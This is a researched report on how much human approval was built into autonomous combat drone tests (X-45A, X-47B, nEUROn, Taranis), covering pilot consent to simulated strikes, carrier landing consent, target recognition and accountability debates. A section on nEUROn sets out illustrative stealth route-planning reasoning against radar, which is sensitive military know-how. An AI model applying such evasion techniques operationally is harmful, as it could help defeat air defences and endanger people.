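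#### Two aircraft and one pilot

Block 2 ended with a flight in which one operator supervised both X-45As. According to DARPA's *X-45A Demonstrates First Multi-Vehicle Operations* (2004), on 1 August 2004 the two aircraft joined a preset formation at the operator's command. Each kept its position relative to a simulated third aircraft and shared its flight data with the other over a radio link. They stayed more than a mile apart and made no attacks. DARPA expected that one operator would eventually monitor at least four aircraft.

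The two X-45As flew a simulated attack on 4 February 2005. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center, they flew a patrol pattern until they received an alert about a target. The aircraft then worked out which had the best position, fuel and notional weapons for the attack. One changed course, and the pilot on the ground consented to the attack on a simulated anti-aircraft site. A second, previously disguised threat then appeared, and the other aircraft "destroyed" it.

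The Air Force Flight Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021) also describes this test. According to this account, the aircraft "autonomously identified" two pop-up threats, planned their attacks and jointly destroyed them. It does not mention the pilot's consent. The same page describes ground pilots making the higher-level decisions, so it does not contradict the fuller account, but a reader who saw only the short description of the test could easily conclude that the aircraft had attacked without permission.

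"Identified" also overstates what the aircraft did. Danger Room's *The Secret History Of Boeings Killer Drone*, a 2011 history that relied heavily on Boeing insiders, describes the radars and missiles in this test as signals inside Boeing's control software, following a script that the company's engineers had written. The aircraft responded with preprogrammed tactics. A scripted signal can test whether the software reacts correctly to a threat, but not whether a sensor can tell a missile radar from something harmless.

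#### Flight 52

Boeing first flew the Block 4 software on 13 May 2005, on the X-45A's 51st flight, to check that the functions of the previous block still worked (Boeing, 2005). Its managers wanted the new software to attack targets and respond to changes in the threat. On the next flight, the aircraft climbed to 29,000 feet and entered the test range, where several simulated missile-site emitters came on. Boeing reported that the aircraft "autonomously created its own flight plan" to stay out of the missiles' lethal range. It then attacked a simulated priority target, made a simulated damage assessment and returned to base.

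Boeing's account of the October 2004 flight mentioned that the pilot agreed to the new route before the aircraft followed it. Its press release on flight 52 mentioned no such step and said only that the pilot-operator "always managed" the aircraft. Boeing may have allowed the software to fly around threats without asking, which would fit the purpose of Block 4, or it may have left the step out because the release was short. The word "managed" is too vague to show which is true, or what role the pilot had in the attack.

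#### The exercise of 10 August 2005

Boeing was more specific about the last and most complicated mission. Two X-45As took off from Edwards to attack ground radars and missile launchers before the enemy could use them. The mission then ran as follows:

1. Onboard software worked out the best route through the "area of action", a block of the test range measuring 30 by 60 miles.
2. The pilot approved the plan, and the two aircraft entered the area.
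3. A simulated pop-up threat appeared, and they manoeuvred to avoid it.
4. The aircraft determined which of them had the best position, weapons and fuel to attack the higher-priority target.
5. The pilot authorized the attack, and the aircraft simulated dropping weapons.
6. The pair engaged a second simulated target and flew home.

The pilot was Mark Witsken, a Boeing test pilot, pictured at his console in a version of Boeing's release on DefenceTalk. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force also says that the pilot checked the software's plan before the attack. In both accounts, the choice of aircraft came before this check, so the pilot was judging an attack that the software had already planned. Judging the plan is less work than making it, and it still leaves the decision to use force with a person, provided that the person has the time and information to refuse.

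Boeing described the targets as "pre-identified". The team knew before takeoff which radars and launchers it wanted to attack, so the aircraft had little to do to identify them. A DARPA statement in DefenceTalk's *X-45A J-UCAS Completes Test Flight Program* (2005) lists a harder task, determining which targets were off-limits and which had the highest priority. DARPA did not explain how the software did this. The software could have compared positions with a stored list, which would be useful in war but much simpler than recognising a hospital or a friendly radar.

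According to *Boeing X-45 / X-46* (Parsch, 2005), an independent reference page, the operator also changed the target priorities during the final mission, and the system replanned. Of all the reported tests, this came closest to the 1998 clause on re-targeting. Parsch does not give the time between the change and the simulated release, so it is unclear whether the crew could have changed its mind at the last moment.

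Boeing mentioned the pilot's authorization before the first simulated attack but not before the second, and the Flight Test Center's February account has the same gap. The simplest explanation is that each writer described the procedure once and saw no need to repeat it. It is also possible that one consent covered both targets, which would have been a step towards the broad reading of the 1998 rule. The first explanation is more likely, because Thrasher had said the programme would begin with an operator who knew what he was aiming at, but the published accounts do not rule out a single consent.

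### The claim of attack "without human intervention"

In 2011, Breaking Defense's *Next Step for Armed, Thinking Drones* stated that the X-45 had proved it could steer into defended territory, identify targets and fire weapons, "all without human intervention". This is a stronger claim than anything DARPA or Boeing published about the tests, and the evidence for these abilities differs greatly from one to another.

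The claim about steering is mostly right. The X-45A flew itself, and by 2005 its software could plan routes around simulated threats, although the pilot approved the route in the exercise of 10 August. The claim about identifying targets is weak because the final exercise used pre-identified targets and the February test used scripted signals to simulate the enemy. As for firing weapons, the aircraft released two inert bombs. Boeing credited the first release to "human direction", and DARPA listed three human commands before the second. According to published accounts, the pilot also consented to the simulated attacks of February and August 2005.

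Most readers would take "without human intervention" to mean that nobody approved the attack, but the phrase is accurate only in the sense that nobody flew the aircraft by hand or pressed a button to open the bay doors. The article is more cautious a few lines earlier, explaining that such aircraft would still need a person to supply the mission's parameters before the flight. At the time of the tests, MIT Technology Review's *The Ascent of the Robotic Attack Jet* (2005) described the planned aircraft as more autonomous than anything before them but "always under the ultimate control of a person".

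DARPA and Boeing had reasons to reassure the public about human control, so their statements about it are not conclusive. But they were also promoting autonomy, and they never announced an attack made without a pilot's approval, which would have been a striking first. Accounts from the Air Force museum and the Flight Test Center also mention the pilot's check or consent, though they may be based on the same company releases.

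The article also quotes an anonymous Boeing engineer who had worked on the X-45. "The main issue we always ran into was that no one trusted it," the engineer said, then asked who would be penalized if a nearly autonomous aircraft bombed a school bus instead of a supply truck. The school bus was hypothetical, and the engineer did not claim that the X-45A had ever attacked without approval. The remark suggests that at least some people at Boeing thought concerns about trust and accountability limited the aircraft more than technology did.

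That view deserves some caution because it comes from one unnamed person at a company that had lost the Navy contract to Northrop Grumman and had good reason to present its software as capable. Distrust may well have kept the pilot's consent in place during the tests, but it cannot be the origin of the rule, which DARPA and the Air Force wrote four years before the X-45A first flew. The engineer's worry about the school bus is also partly technical, since nobody had yet shown that the aircraft's sensors and software could tell a bus from a truck.

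## X-47B: autonomous carrier flight without weapons

Boeing used the X-45A to rehearse attacks that a pilot approved. The X-47B programme excluded weapons and aimed to show that a tailless uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier, so the documented human approvals concern landing, taxiing and refuelling.

### What the mission operator did

The mission operator gave the X-47B tasks, such as flying to a point on the map or breaking off an approach, without a stick or throttle. Breaking Defense reported in May 2013 that operators used ordinary computer mice, plus a special hand controller for landings. The flight computer worked out how to bank, climb and set the engine. Captain Jaime Engdahl, who managed the programme for the Navy, said the aircraft was "always autonomous" but that the operator "always has a direct link to the air vehicle" and could order it to turn, climb or abandon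 a landing.

Most of the X-47B's flying was automatic rather than autonomous, though very precise. According to Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* (2013), the aircraft never took a course of action that people had not programmed beforehand. Even when it gave up a landing by itself, it flew a preset pattern back for another try. The X-45A's software had planned new routes around simulated threats in 2004 and 2005, but neither the Navy nor Northrop Grumman reported a similar test of the X-47B.

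Other people on the ship gave orders too. Popular Science's *I Am Warplane* (2012) describes how engineers reduced the carrier's operations manual, more than 100 pages long, to 53 digital commands. NAVAIR's *Navy UCAS lab gives the fleet a glimpse* describes simulator trials in which air traffic controllers at first spoke to the mission operator, who typed in the command, and later sent instructions directly to the simulated aircraft.

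People controlled the X-47B most directly when it taxied on deck. It could not recognize the hand signals that deck crews use, so a deck operator drove it with a wireless controller. Northrop Grumman developed the controller, which operated the engine thrust, brakes and nose wheel.

### A carrier landing, step by step

A carrier's runway is short and moves in several directions at once. On the USS *George H.W. Bush*, the aircraft's hook should touch down about 205 feet from the stern, and a height error of one foot is enough to make it miss. The Navy therefore put the ship and the aircraft on one digital network and had both use precise satellite navigation. Engineers first tested the system in July 2011 on a crewed F/A-18, which made six arrested landings without the pilot touching the stick.

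Tucker (2013), in *Talking to No One*, interviewed the landing signal officer for the first X-47B landings, Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds. Such officers stand near the stern and decide whether each approaching aircraft may land. Combined with the Popular Science accounts, the interview gives this sequence:

1. The ship sent its position, speed and pitch to the aircraft 100 times a second. The aircraft compared these with its own position and adjusted its path to match the moving deck.
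2. The mission operator watched from a ready room on the ship and could order a wave-off, which means abandoning the approach and going round again.
3. At a little over a mile, Reynolds took charge of the decision. He pressed the switch that shows a crewed jet green lights, and for the X-47B it also sent a message that he called "the digital consent for the aircraft to land".
4. If no signal arrived, the aircraft would wave off by itself at 200 feet above the water.
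5. In the last three and a half seconds the software blocked all automatic wave-offs, and only Reynolds could stop the landing.

The human role therefore changed within a few seconds. Down to 200 feet, a person was in the loop, because the aircraft could not land without consent. In the final seconds, Reynolds was on the loop, because the landing would go ahead unless he objected. The Navy had good reason to make this switch, since a sudden automatic climb just short of the deck could be more dangerous than landing.

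At 120 miles an hour on a 3.5-degree path, and ignoring the ship's motion, the aircraft would descend through 200 feet about 13 seconds before reaching a deck 60 feet above the water. An approval step can work in so little time when the officer can see the aircraft and has only one simple question to answer. A person judging an unfamiliar target from a radar image has a much harder task.

### The sea trials of 2013 to 2015

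The X-47B made its first catapult launch at sea on 14 May 2013, beginning a 65-minute flight that also tested a handover between operators. The operator aboard the *George H.W. Bush* passed control to one at the Patuxent River air station in Maryland, who supervised the landing, according to NAVAIR's *A 'watershed event'*.

On 10 July the aircraft landed on the carrier at 1:39 p.m. and caught the third arresting wire, then took off, landed again and caught the second, according to Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B's First Autonomous Carrier Landing* (2013). The third attempt failed because of a fault in one of the aircraft's three navigation computers, which constantly checked one another, according to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013). Four miles from the ship, two of the computers detected that the third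 had failed. The aircraft pulled up by itself and waited for instructions, and the test team then sent it to a NASA airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, which was closer than Patuxent River.

The software only followed a rule to break off, and people chose where the aircraft should go next. The operator link worked throughout, so the incident is good evidence that the aircraft could handle a computer fault, but not that it could operate without its crew.

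Five days later the other X-47B also turned back from a planned landing because of what the Navy called a minor problem with test instruments (*Drone Aborts Fourth Carrier Landing Attempt* (2013)). Two of the four landings attempted that July succeeded. NAVAIR later listed 16 approaches: five planned wave-off tests, nine touch-and-goes and two landings. These account for all 16, so the list apparently leaves out the unplanned wave-off of 10 July.

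The Navy flew the X-47B alongside a crewed F/A-18 from the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* on 17 August 2014. Both aircraft used the same landing pattern, at about 1,200 feet. Wings Magazine reports that the drone touched down and took off again to check its systems, then landed, and that a deck operator steered it clear so the jet could land behind it. Northrop Grumman (2014) said that mission operators on the ship had "full control" during these manoeuvres.

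The last test, on 22 April 2015, was the first in-flight refuelling of an uncrewed aircraft. The X-47B flew up to a tanker, waited for clearance from its crew, steered its probe into the basket at the end of the hose, and took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel. NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* says that the X-47B exchanged messages with equipment aboard the tanker and used command and navigation methods similar to those of the carrier landings. As in the earlier tests, it was working with a friendly craft that shared data with it.

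### Constant contact and a silent strike

Although autonomous, the X-47B still depended on its radio. Its landing system needed a steady stream of data from the ship, and the aircraft needed a signal of consent to land. Electronic Design's *Autonomous Aerial Refueling Highlights Command-Control of Unmanned Aircraft* gives the intended area of operations as within 50 nautical miles of a carrier, although the aircraft's range was more than 2,100 nautical miles.

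Engineers prepared the X-47B for a lost data link. If the link failed during an approach, the aircraft would fly past the ship and loop round for another attempt. If contact never returned, it would look for somewhere to land ashore or, as a last resort, ditch in the sea. But Engdahl told a briefing in early 2012 that the programme would not deliberately break contact in flight, Friess reports in *Carrier Drone Ramping Up*. The aircraft had three radio links, and a crewed aircraft would follow it on every test at Patuxent River. Keeping contact was sensible for an expensive prototype near a populated coast, but it meant the Navy had no plan to test in the air how the aircraft behaved when cut off.

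Some of what the Navy learned would help on a strike mission. Because the X-47B flew itself between commands, a similar aircraft could follow a planned route for hours without continuous steering signals. It could also return and land once it regained contact with the ship.

The X-47B never had to find anything that was not helping it. A carrier sends its exact position to a landing aircraft, but in the middle of a combat mission the aircraft may have to find a missile launcher whose crew is trying to hide. The Navy also did no sensor or weapons tests, so Connor, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, concluded that the programme had not shown such an aircraft could survive in defended airspace. The X-47B's incomplete stealth also limited what it could show about hiding its radio signals.

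### The empty weapon bays

The X-47B had two weapons bays because the demonstrator had to fly like an armed aircraft. Each bay could hold a 2,000-pound bomb, but neither ever carried one. In 2012 one contained measuring instruments and the other was empty, and a year later Popular Science reported that the bays had carried only ballast and test equipment.

The Navy said in January 2012 that it had no plans to arm the X-47B, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New drone has no pilot anywhere, so who's accountable?*. Engdahl told his 2012 audience that the programme would do no weapons work, and he repeated this in August 2013, as Military.com's *Navy: X-47B Drone Won't Be a Killer* (2013) reported. The same article quoted the Navy's official aim of supporting later aircraft capable of "penetrating strike". The assurance therefore covered only the two X-47Bs and left open whether their successors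 would be armed.

In 2011, IEEE Spectrum's *X-47B Robot Aircraft Will Do It All With a Mouse Click* reported that Northrop Grumman would not say whether autonomous flights would one day include autonomous weapon release. Carl Johnson, the Northrop vice-president in charge of the X-47B, told Breaking Defense that year that an uncrewed aircraft could find a target, identify it and pass the coordinates to a weapon, but "it won't do that unless it's told to".

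Johnson was talking about uncrewed aircraft in general, and the X-47B had no targeting sensors, so his remark is not evidence that the X-47B could do any of this. "Told to" could mean consent to one target or to a whole class of targets, though Johnson's comment that there was "still a need for a human in the loop" fits the first better.

Breaking Defense treated this need as a handicap. It cited a 2009 experiment by Missy Cummings of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which one person coordinated many highly autonomous drones and the group did better the less that person intervened. The result is relevant to how many aircraft one operator should manage, but it does not settle who should approve an attack, because the experiment measured how well the drones performed their tasks, not whether they chose lawful targets.

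### Who would answer for a mistake

The X-47B became a focus for arguments about armed robots even though it was unarmed. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that lethal action needs a clear chain of accountability and that "the robot cannot be held accountable". He said those accountable might instead be the commander who used the weapon, the politician who authorized it, the military's buyers or the manufacturer.

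Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, developed the objection and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that holding a commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for an attack the machine had chosen would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing the machine would be pointless. Victims would then get no justice, and nothing would deter the next violation. Peter Singer, who wrote a book on robotic warfare, thought the law could handle such cases. He proposed prosecuting a programmer whose error destroyed a village, and holding a commander responsible if orders he had authorized contributed to a war crime.

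Much of this disagreement depends on whether a commander could reasonably have predicted what the aircraft would do. If so, Singer's rule works much as it does for other weapons. It becomes weaker as the software makes more of the decisions itself, the case that worried Human Rights Watch.

Human Rights Watch counted the X-47B among the precursors of such weapons, with people "on the loop for the time being". That label fits how the operator supervised the flying, but it doesn't apply to attacks, because the aircraft had no weapons and so there was no release decision to supervise.

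Popular Science responded to the "killer robot" charge by noting that the X-47B was a technology demonstrator and that the only two ever built would probably end up in museums. This was correct about the aircraft, but the objection was also about what would follow. After the May 2013 launch, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told the Associated Press that the line should be drawn at "a fully autonomous system that is weaponized" (*US Navy launches unmanned aircraft from carrier* (2013)). By that standard the X-47B was acceptable. The Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons the year before, so the debate was moving towards the rules for later aircraft.

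### The Navy's next aircraft becomes a tanker

The X-47B's intended successor was UCLASS, short for Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike. In June 2011 a senior Pentagon council approved the need for a "persistent, survivable" carrier aircraft for surveillance and precision strike. In 2012 the council narrowed the request, according to a U.S. Navy budget document. The aircraft would fly mainly where defences were absent or weak, and would have only a supporting role in heavily defended areas. Gertler traces the same shift towards less demanding requirements.

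The case for an aircraft that could penetrate strong defences was that Chinese anti-ship missiles were pushing carriers further from shore, and the carriers' jets lacked the range to compensate. Connor points out that this left the Navy almost entirely dependent on the Tomahawk cruise missile for deep strikes, and that the Tomahawk was poorly suited to moving targets. The objections were mostly about cost and risk. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2015) warned that a strike-focused design could be more demanding and expensive, and said the dispute was delaying the programme. Connor added that finding and hitting mobile, camouflaged targets would take substantial advances in artificial intelligence and sensors.

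Other interests were involved. Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray* suggested that a surveillance drone would be less threatening to future crewed aircraft, and that less need for stealth would favour General Atomics' conventional design over three rival flying wings. It also reported that the Navy was at odds with Congress, where the House Subcommittee on Seapower and Projection Forces held a hearing on the programme in July 2014.

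The choice also affected control. A surveillance aircraft in safe airspace could stay in contact with its crew, much as the X-47B did, but a penetrating strike aircraft would need rules for long periods of radio silence. UCLASS ended before the Navy had to set such rules publicly.

In February 2016 the Navy turned UCLASS into a tanker programme. According to GAO, the Navy had planned to spend more than $3 billion on UCLASS through 2022. POGO (2018), a Washington watchdog group, described the programme's path from stealthy attack aircraft to spy plane to "flying gas station". Northrop Grumman withdrew from the competition in 2017, and Boeing won it with the MQ-25 Stingray, which has a fuselage and tail instead of a flying-wing shape and can carry 15,000 pounds of fuel.

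The MQ-25 first flew in September 2019 and refuelled a crewed aircraft in June 2021. That December, Boeing and the Navy tested the aircraft on the deck of the *George H.W. Bush*. A Boeing operator watched the deck crew's hand signals and passed them to the aircraft with a handheld controller, much as Northrop Grumman's deck operators had done for the X-47B.

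## nEUROn: automatic target recognition and approval from the ground

nEUROn's engineers wanted it to find ground vehicles that don't report their position and may have moved since they were last seen. This was harder than finding the ships the X-47B landed on, which reported their position to it. In 2014 Louis and colleagues listed "automatic detection and recognition of re-locatable ground targets" among the main goals. The aircraft was to do this with an onboard optical sensor and without an enemy detecting it. The Italian partner, Alenia Aermacchi, was responsible for much of this work.

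### From search to weapon release

Taken together, the presentation by Louis and colleagues and Alenia's own statements describe an attack in seven steps:

1. The aircraft flies a planned route to the area where the targets may be.
2. An infrared sensor scans the ground.
3. Software detects possible targets in the images.
4. The software tries to recognize what type of target each one is.
5. The aircraft sends the image of a recognized target to the ground station.
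6. A person on the ground confirms the target and authorizes the attack.
7. The aircraft releases the weapon.

Automatic target recognition software goes beyond detecting that something is there and identifies its type by comparing images with stored types. It can only identify the types it has stored, so it will give a vehicle of any other type either no label or a wrong one.

The Italian company Selex Galileo supplied the sensor. According to Aviation Week's *Defense Spotlight Neuron Development Testing*, it works in the mid-wave infrared and views through a large flush window, with a field of view of more than 90 degrees. An infrared sensor only receives heat, so the search gives off no signal, whereas the X-45A's synthetic aperture radar had to transmit to make an image. nEUROn's difficulty comes at step 5, when it must transmit the picture over the Thales radio link.

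Operators could also do more of the searching. Louis and colleagues describe a reconnaissance mode in which the operator picks points of interest, or the software follows high-contrast objects, and the images reach the ground in real time. They list this separately from the "autonomous recognition and attack system", in which the operator sees a target the software has already recognized.

Alenia called its part of the system the Smart Integrated Weapon Bay, though the name covers much more than the bay itself. In an early statement on DefenceTalk, the company described it as having "full subsystem management autonomy" and sending a request for approval to the ground station commander. The autonomy described there therefore covers running the system's own equipment and finding a target, while the commander decides whether to attack.

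At step 6, a person approves one target after a sensor has found it, which is the narrow kind of consent from the American debate of 1998. The other six steps could run in the same order without this approval. People have already planned the route and chosen the target types that the software can recognize, and a commander giving prior consent to attack a whole class of targets would set similar limits. The approval is the main difference between nEUROn's design and an aircraft that attacks on such prior consent.

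### Testing the recognition software

A target's temperature, the angle of view and the background all affect how easily such a system can find it. An infrared sensor detects differences in heat, so a truck with a warm engine stands out on cool ground, but one parked for hours may be close to the temperature of the soil around it. The truck's outline also differs from the front, the side and above, so the software needs many stored views of each type of target. Sunlit rocks and buildings add other warm shapes to the image.

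Tuning the software is a trade-off, because a more sensitive detector finds more cool vehicles but also mistakes more rocks for vehicles. The team estimated the probability of detection and recognition by computer, using what Louis and colleagues call "large sets of synthetic images" that accounted for both the scene and the equipment. Synthetic images are cheap to produce and can cover far more conditions than an aircraft can fly through, but they contain only the difficulties that the engineers thought to include. The reconnaissance flights were still in progress when Louis and colleagues presented their work in 2014.

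The main demonstration came in 2015, when nEUROn flew 12 times from the Decimomannu air base in Sardinia. A 2016 DGA statement, reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Drone NEURON*, describes the campaign as a demonstration of the sensor and of the algorithms that detect and recognize targets automatically. The statement does not give the number of targets or how often the software recognized them correctly.

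The demonstration went beyond the X-45A tests, in which the enemy radars were scripted signals or targets the team had identified beforehand. On nEUROn, software had to recognize targets in images from the aircraft's own sensor. But 12 flights are few for measuring such software's reliability, and the campaign also had to test the aircraft's stealth. A recognizer that was right only 80% of the time would have about one chance in nine of getting ten independent tries all right. Ruling out a true rate below 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take 29 successes in a row. Several passes over the same vehicle on one day would not be independent tries, since the weather, the ground and the vehicle's temperature would hardly change between them.

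Crowded scenes are a harder test because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a search zone holds 2 missile launchers and 500 other vehicles, and that the software recognizes 90% of launchers but mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as launchers. It would report about seven launchers, of which about five would be other vehicles.

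In that case the person at step 6 would have to refuse most requests. Whether they could do so depends on the image quality and how much they trust the software.

### Routes for the lowest radar signature

Dassault Aviation's *Aim of the programme* lists a "penetration mission with discrete trajectory" as a goal achieved in flight. "Discrete" is probably a literal translation of the French *discrète*, meaning unobtrusive, so the team apparently flew at least one route meant to keep the aircraft hard to detect. Dassault gives no details of the route, but the way a stealthy aircraft reflects radar limits which routes planners can choose.

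A stealthy aircraft's radar signature varies with the angle from which the radar illuminates it. Its straight edges concentrate most of their reflected energy in a few narrow directions, called spikes. A planner who knows where a radar is can choose a path that keeps the spikes pointed away from it. Flying straight at the radar holds the angle steady but brings the aircraft ever closer. Flying past in a straight line keeps the aircraft farther away, but the radar illuminates its nose, then its side, then its tail, and each spike on that side sweeps across the antenna once.

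A brief exposure to radar may do no harm if it is too short for a defender to form a track. A single echo could be noise or a bird, so radar software usually requires several detections in a row, or nearly so, before it declares a track that a missile crew could use.

In a rough example with illustrative figures, an aircraft flies at 210 metres a second, about Mach 0.7 at altitude, with a spike two degrees wide that points out to one side. The radar turns once every ten seconds and needs three detections to start a track.

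| Closest distance to the radar | Time the spike lies on the radar | Chances to detect it | Track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 7 s | 0 or 1 | No |
| 150 km | 25 s | 2 or 3 | Possibly |

The spike sweeps past the radar faster when the aircraft is closer, so a nearer pass gives the radar fewer looks. It also gives a stronger echo, and the aircraft has to stay hidden from the same radar at every other angle. Brief exposure is riskier against modern radars with electronically steered beams, which can recheck a suspicious spot within a fraction of a second instead of waiting for the antenna to turn. Two separated radars that share their detections would also limit the choice of routes.

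The planner's freedom depends on the aircraft's basic radar signature. Louis and colleagues say only that it is between a hundredth and a thousandth of an older combat aircraft's. Since detection range varies with the fourth root of the signature, a radar that detects the older aircraft at 300 km would detect nEUROn at about 95 km if the ratio is a hundredth, or 53 km if it is a thousandth.

A route planned around radars only works against radars whose positions the planners know. nEUROn learned of new threats through its ground station, so its software could replan around a pop-up radar only if the link was working. The route also has to suit the infrared sensor, whose results depend on the angle of view, and the best angle for hiding from a radar may be a poor one for the sensor.

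### The bomb drop in Sweden

On 2 September 2015, after a dress rehearsal, nEUROn dropped an inert 250-kilogram-class Mk 82 bomb at the Vidsel test range in northern Sweden. Dassault, in a release on DefenceTalk, said the bomb was launched "from an internal bay at high speed". This was a demanding test because opening a bay at speed sends turbulent air through it and exposes a cavity that reflects radar. The team had already flown with the doors open in France. At Vidsel the customer also wanted to verify the aircraft's stealth during the release, according to *T&E of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, an account by FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency.

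Aviation Week reports that the weapon bay system could "paint" a target, which normally means marking it with a laser for a guided bomb to follow. But a basic Mk 82 has no guidance, and the magazine mentions no guidance kit, so the team could have dropped the bomb at a fixed point on the range without using the recognition software.

### Recognition and release in separate campaigns

The three national campaigns account for all 123 flights of the original programme. The DGA's 2016 statement, reproduced by Theatrum Belli, describes how the work was divided among them.

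| Campaign | Flights | Target recognition | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, to February 2015 | 100 | Tests of the sensor | None; bay doors opened in flight |
| Italy, 2015 | 12 | Demonstration of the sensor and the recognition algorithms | None |
| Sweden, 2015 | 11 | None mentioned | Inert bomb, 2 September |

No public account describes a flight in which the aircraft recognized a target, a person approved the attack and the aircraft dropped a weapon on it. According to the DGA, the recognition demonstration took place in Sardinia and the bomb drop in Sweden, months apart. FMV's account of the Vidsel tests covers stealth and the weapon release but does not mention recognition or approval. Louis and colleagues had also listed "weapon release" and "mission experimentation" separately in their 2014 test plan.

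Dassault Aviation never announced a flight in which nEUROn completed a full attack, from acquiring a target to releasing a weapon, although the company was keen to list European firsts and this would have been the programme's most impressive result. Some descriptions suggest that such a flight took place. Aviation Week writes in a single sentence that the weapon bay can acquire a target, classify it, ask the mission commander for approval and release a weapon, but this is a list of what the system can do. Dassault says that the flights achieved both an air-to-ground mission based on finding targets "in autonomous modes" and a weapon release within a "fast decision loop", but these could have been different flights.

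The approval step is the least documented. An operator presumably cleared the Swedish drop, as the design required, but no published account lists the commands. DARPA, by contrast, named three commands for the X-45A's guided bomb. The X-45A test included approval and release but no search for the target, while nEUROn's Italian flights tested the search without dropping a bomb.

### What the partners said about the human role

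The Italian companies described the approval step most explicitly, which was natural because they had built the part of the system that sent the request. According to *nEUROn flight test in Italy*, published by Leonardo, the group that owned Alenia, the weapon bay system sends an approval request to the ground station commander "before the launching of weapons". SAE's *Neuron's busy European summer involves flight test campaign* (2015) gives the same account.

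Dassault's publicity is vaguer. In 2012 Dassault Aviation listed the human role as a technical challenge without stating what that role should be. Its phrase about recognizing targets "in autonomous modes" would be worrying if read alone. In 2016 Dassault also called nEUROn an aircraft "controlled from the ground", although Aviation Week had written that it was "not controlled from the ground" but flew a preprogrammed mission. Dassault was contrasting it with a crewed jet, while the magazine was contrasting it with a remotely piloted drone. Neither description makes clear who approves an attack.

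Saab said even less about weapon approval. It built the avionics and, according to its *Successful first flight for Neuron*, critical parts of the ground station, but that statement does not mention approval. *Framtiden är obemannad*, a marketing briefing by Hildebrand (2015), mentions only that the mission could be replanned in flight before a weapon delivery. In FlightGlobal's *Saab is breaking new ground with studies of UAVs*, Saab's Carleric Weiland said that even a fully autonomous drone needs "someone in charge", but he was talking about planning and air traffic control, not weapons.

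The DGA, which ran the programme for all six governments, spoke publicly about stealth, recognition algorithms and tactics, but did not say in its 2016 and 2020 announcements who would approve an attack.

These differences probably reflect each organisation's share of the work more than any disagreement. Engineers from Dassault, Alenia and Saab all helped write the 2014 presentation, which put "target validation" and "firing authorization" under the operators' control. It is the best evidence of a common position, but it covers only the demonstrator. Dassault's teams operated the aircraft in all the campaigns, so the person in the loop worked with a test crew on a controlled range, not with an air force squadron under attack.

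### The later French campaigns

From 2016 the DGA used nEUROn mainly to learn how a stealthy drone performs against defences. Earlier tests had included a 90-minute flight against four aircraft carrying different fighter radars. The new campaigns added trials with the carrier *Charles de Gaulle* in July 2016 and January 2019, and flights against an operational system from Spain.

After more than 130 flights, the DGA measured the aircraft's radar signature again in its chamber at Bruz, near Rennes. Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, told Le Journal de l'Aviation that the aim was to see how well the stealth had lasted after some years of flying. Dassault described the results as excellent, as it had in 2013, but gave no figures.

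Jennings reported in *nEUROn UCAV informing FCAS/SCAF development* that the fifth French campaign, announced in February 2020, included a flight with five Rafale fighters and an AWACS radar aircraft "in multiple tactical configurations". One objective was to study defensive tactics against a drone like nEUROn, according to Air Recognition's *Neuron returns on development of future air combat system*. The French therefore used the aircraft partly as a stand-in for an enemy drone.

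The DGA expected the results to guide the Future Combat Air System, a project with Germany and Spain. The project's fighter program has since collapsed (Newdick, 2026, *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*). Dassault now expects nEUROn's technology to benefit the stealth combat drone that France plans to fly alongside the Rafale.

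## Taranis: three flight modes and a mission commander's approval

During the second series of Taranis flights, in the winter of 2013–14, BAE Systems flew a mission that ran from target search to a simulated attack. AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014) reports that the mission began with automatic taxiing and takeoff, continued with search, attack and damage assessment, and ended with an automatic landing. Chris Garside, a BAE engineering director, called it "a realistic operational scenario". No published account describes a nEUROn flight that ran all the way from target search to weapon release.

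The fullest description of how the aircraft worked came two years later, when three BAE staff spoke to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London on 11 May 2016 (All In London, *Flight Testing Taranis*, 2016).

### Automatic, autonomous and manual flight

AINonline reported that Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, told the society Taranis had three flight modes. In automatic mode, which resembles the autopilot of a crewed aircraft, Taranis followed a chain of waypoints in three dimensions. Each waypoint included speed, altitude, turn radius and other data, and some included a command to raise or lower the landing gear. The distance between waypoints determined how quickly the aircraft made a change. As a hypothetical example, descending 300 metres between waypoints 10 km apart requires a 3% slope, and halving the distance doubles the slope. The second test flight had 47 waypoints.

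With no pilot aboard to improvise, the team had to plan in advance how the aircraft would get from one test to the next and how it would repeat a test that had gone wrong.

Taranis entered and left autonomous mode at waypoints specified beforehand. Between them, the software chose the route within a box of airspace set by planners, while the sensor searched for the kinds of target they had selected, such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. *Off the Leash* (Burt 2018), a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes Wiggall telling FlightGlobal that the aircraft "does think for itself" but "can only fly in certain areas". It would fly around the box until it had completed its mission or the crew told it to come back.

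During the search, the test team inserted pop-up threats, such as a surface-to-air missile system, to see whether the aircraft would steer around them. AINonline does not report how often it did. In a similar X-45A test in 2004, the pilot agreed to the new route before the aircraft followed it. Garside said Taranis could create its own path to a target but "seeks approval", which could mean approval of the route, the attack or both.

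The box lay inside the huge Woomera range. Because the range was empty, Wiggall said, "we only had to prove that we could stay within it". The team did not have to show that an aircraft choosing its own path could share airspace with other traffic.

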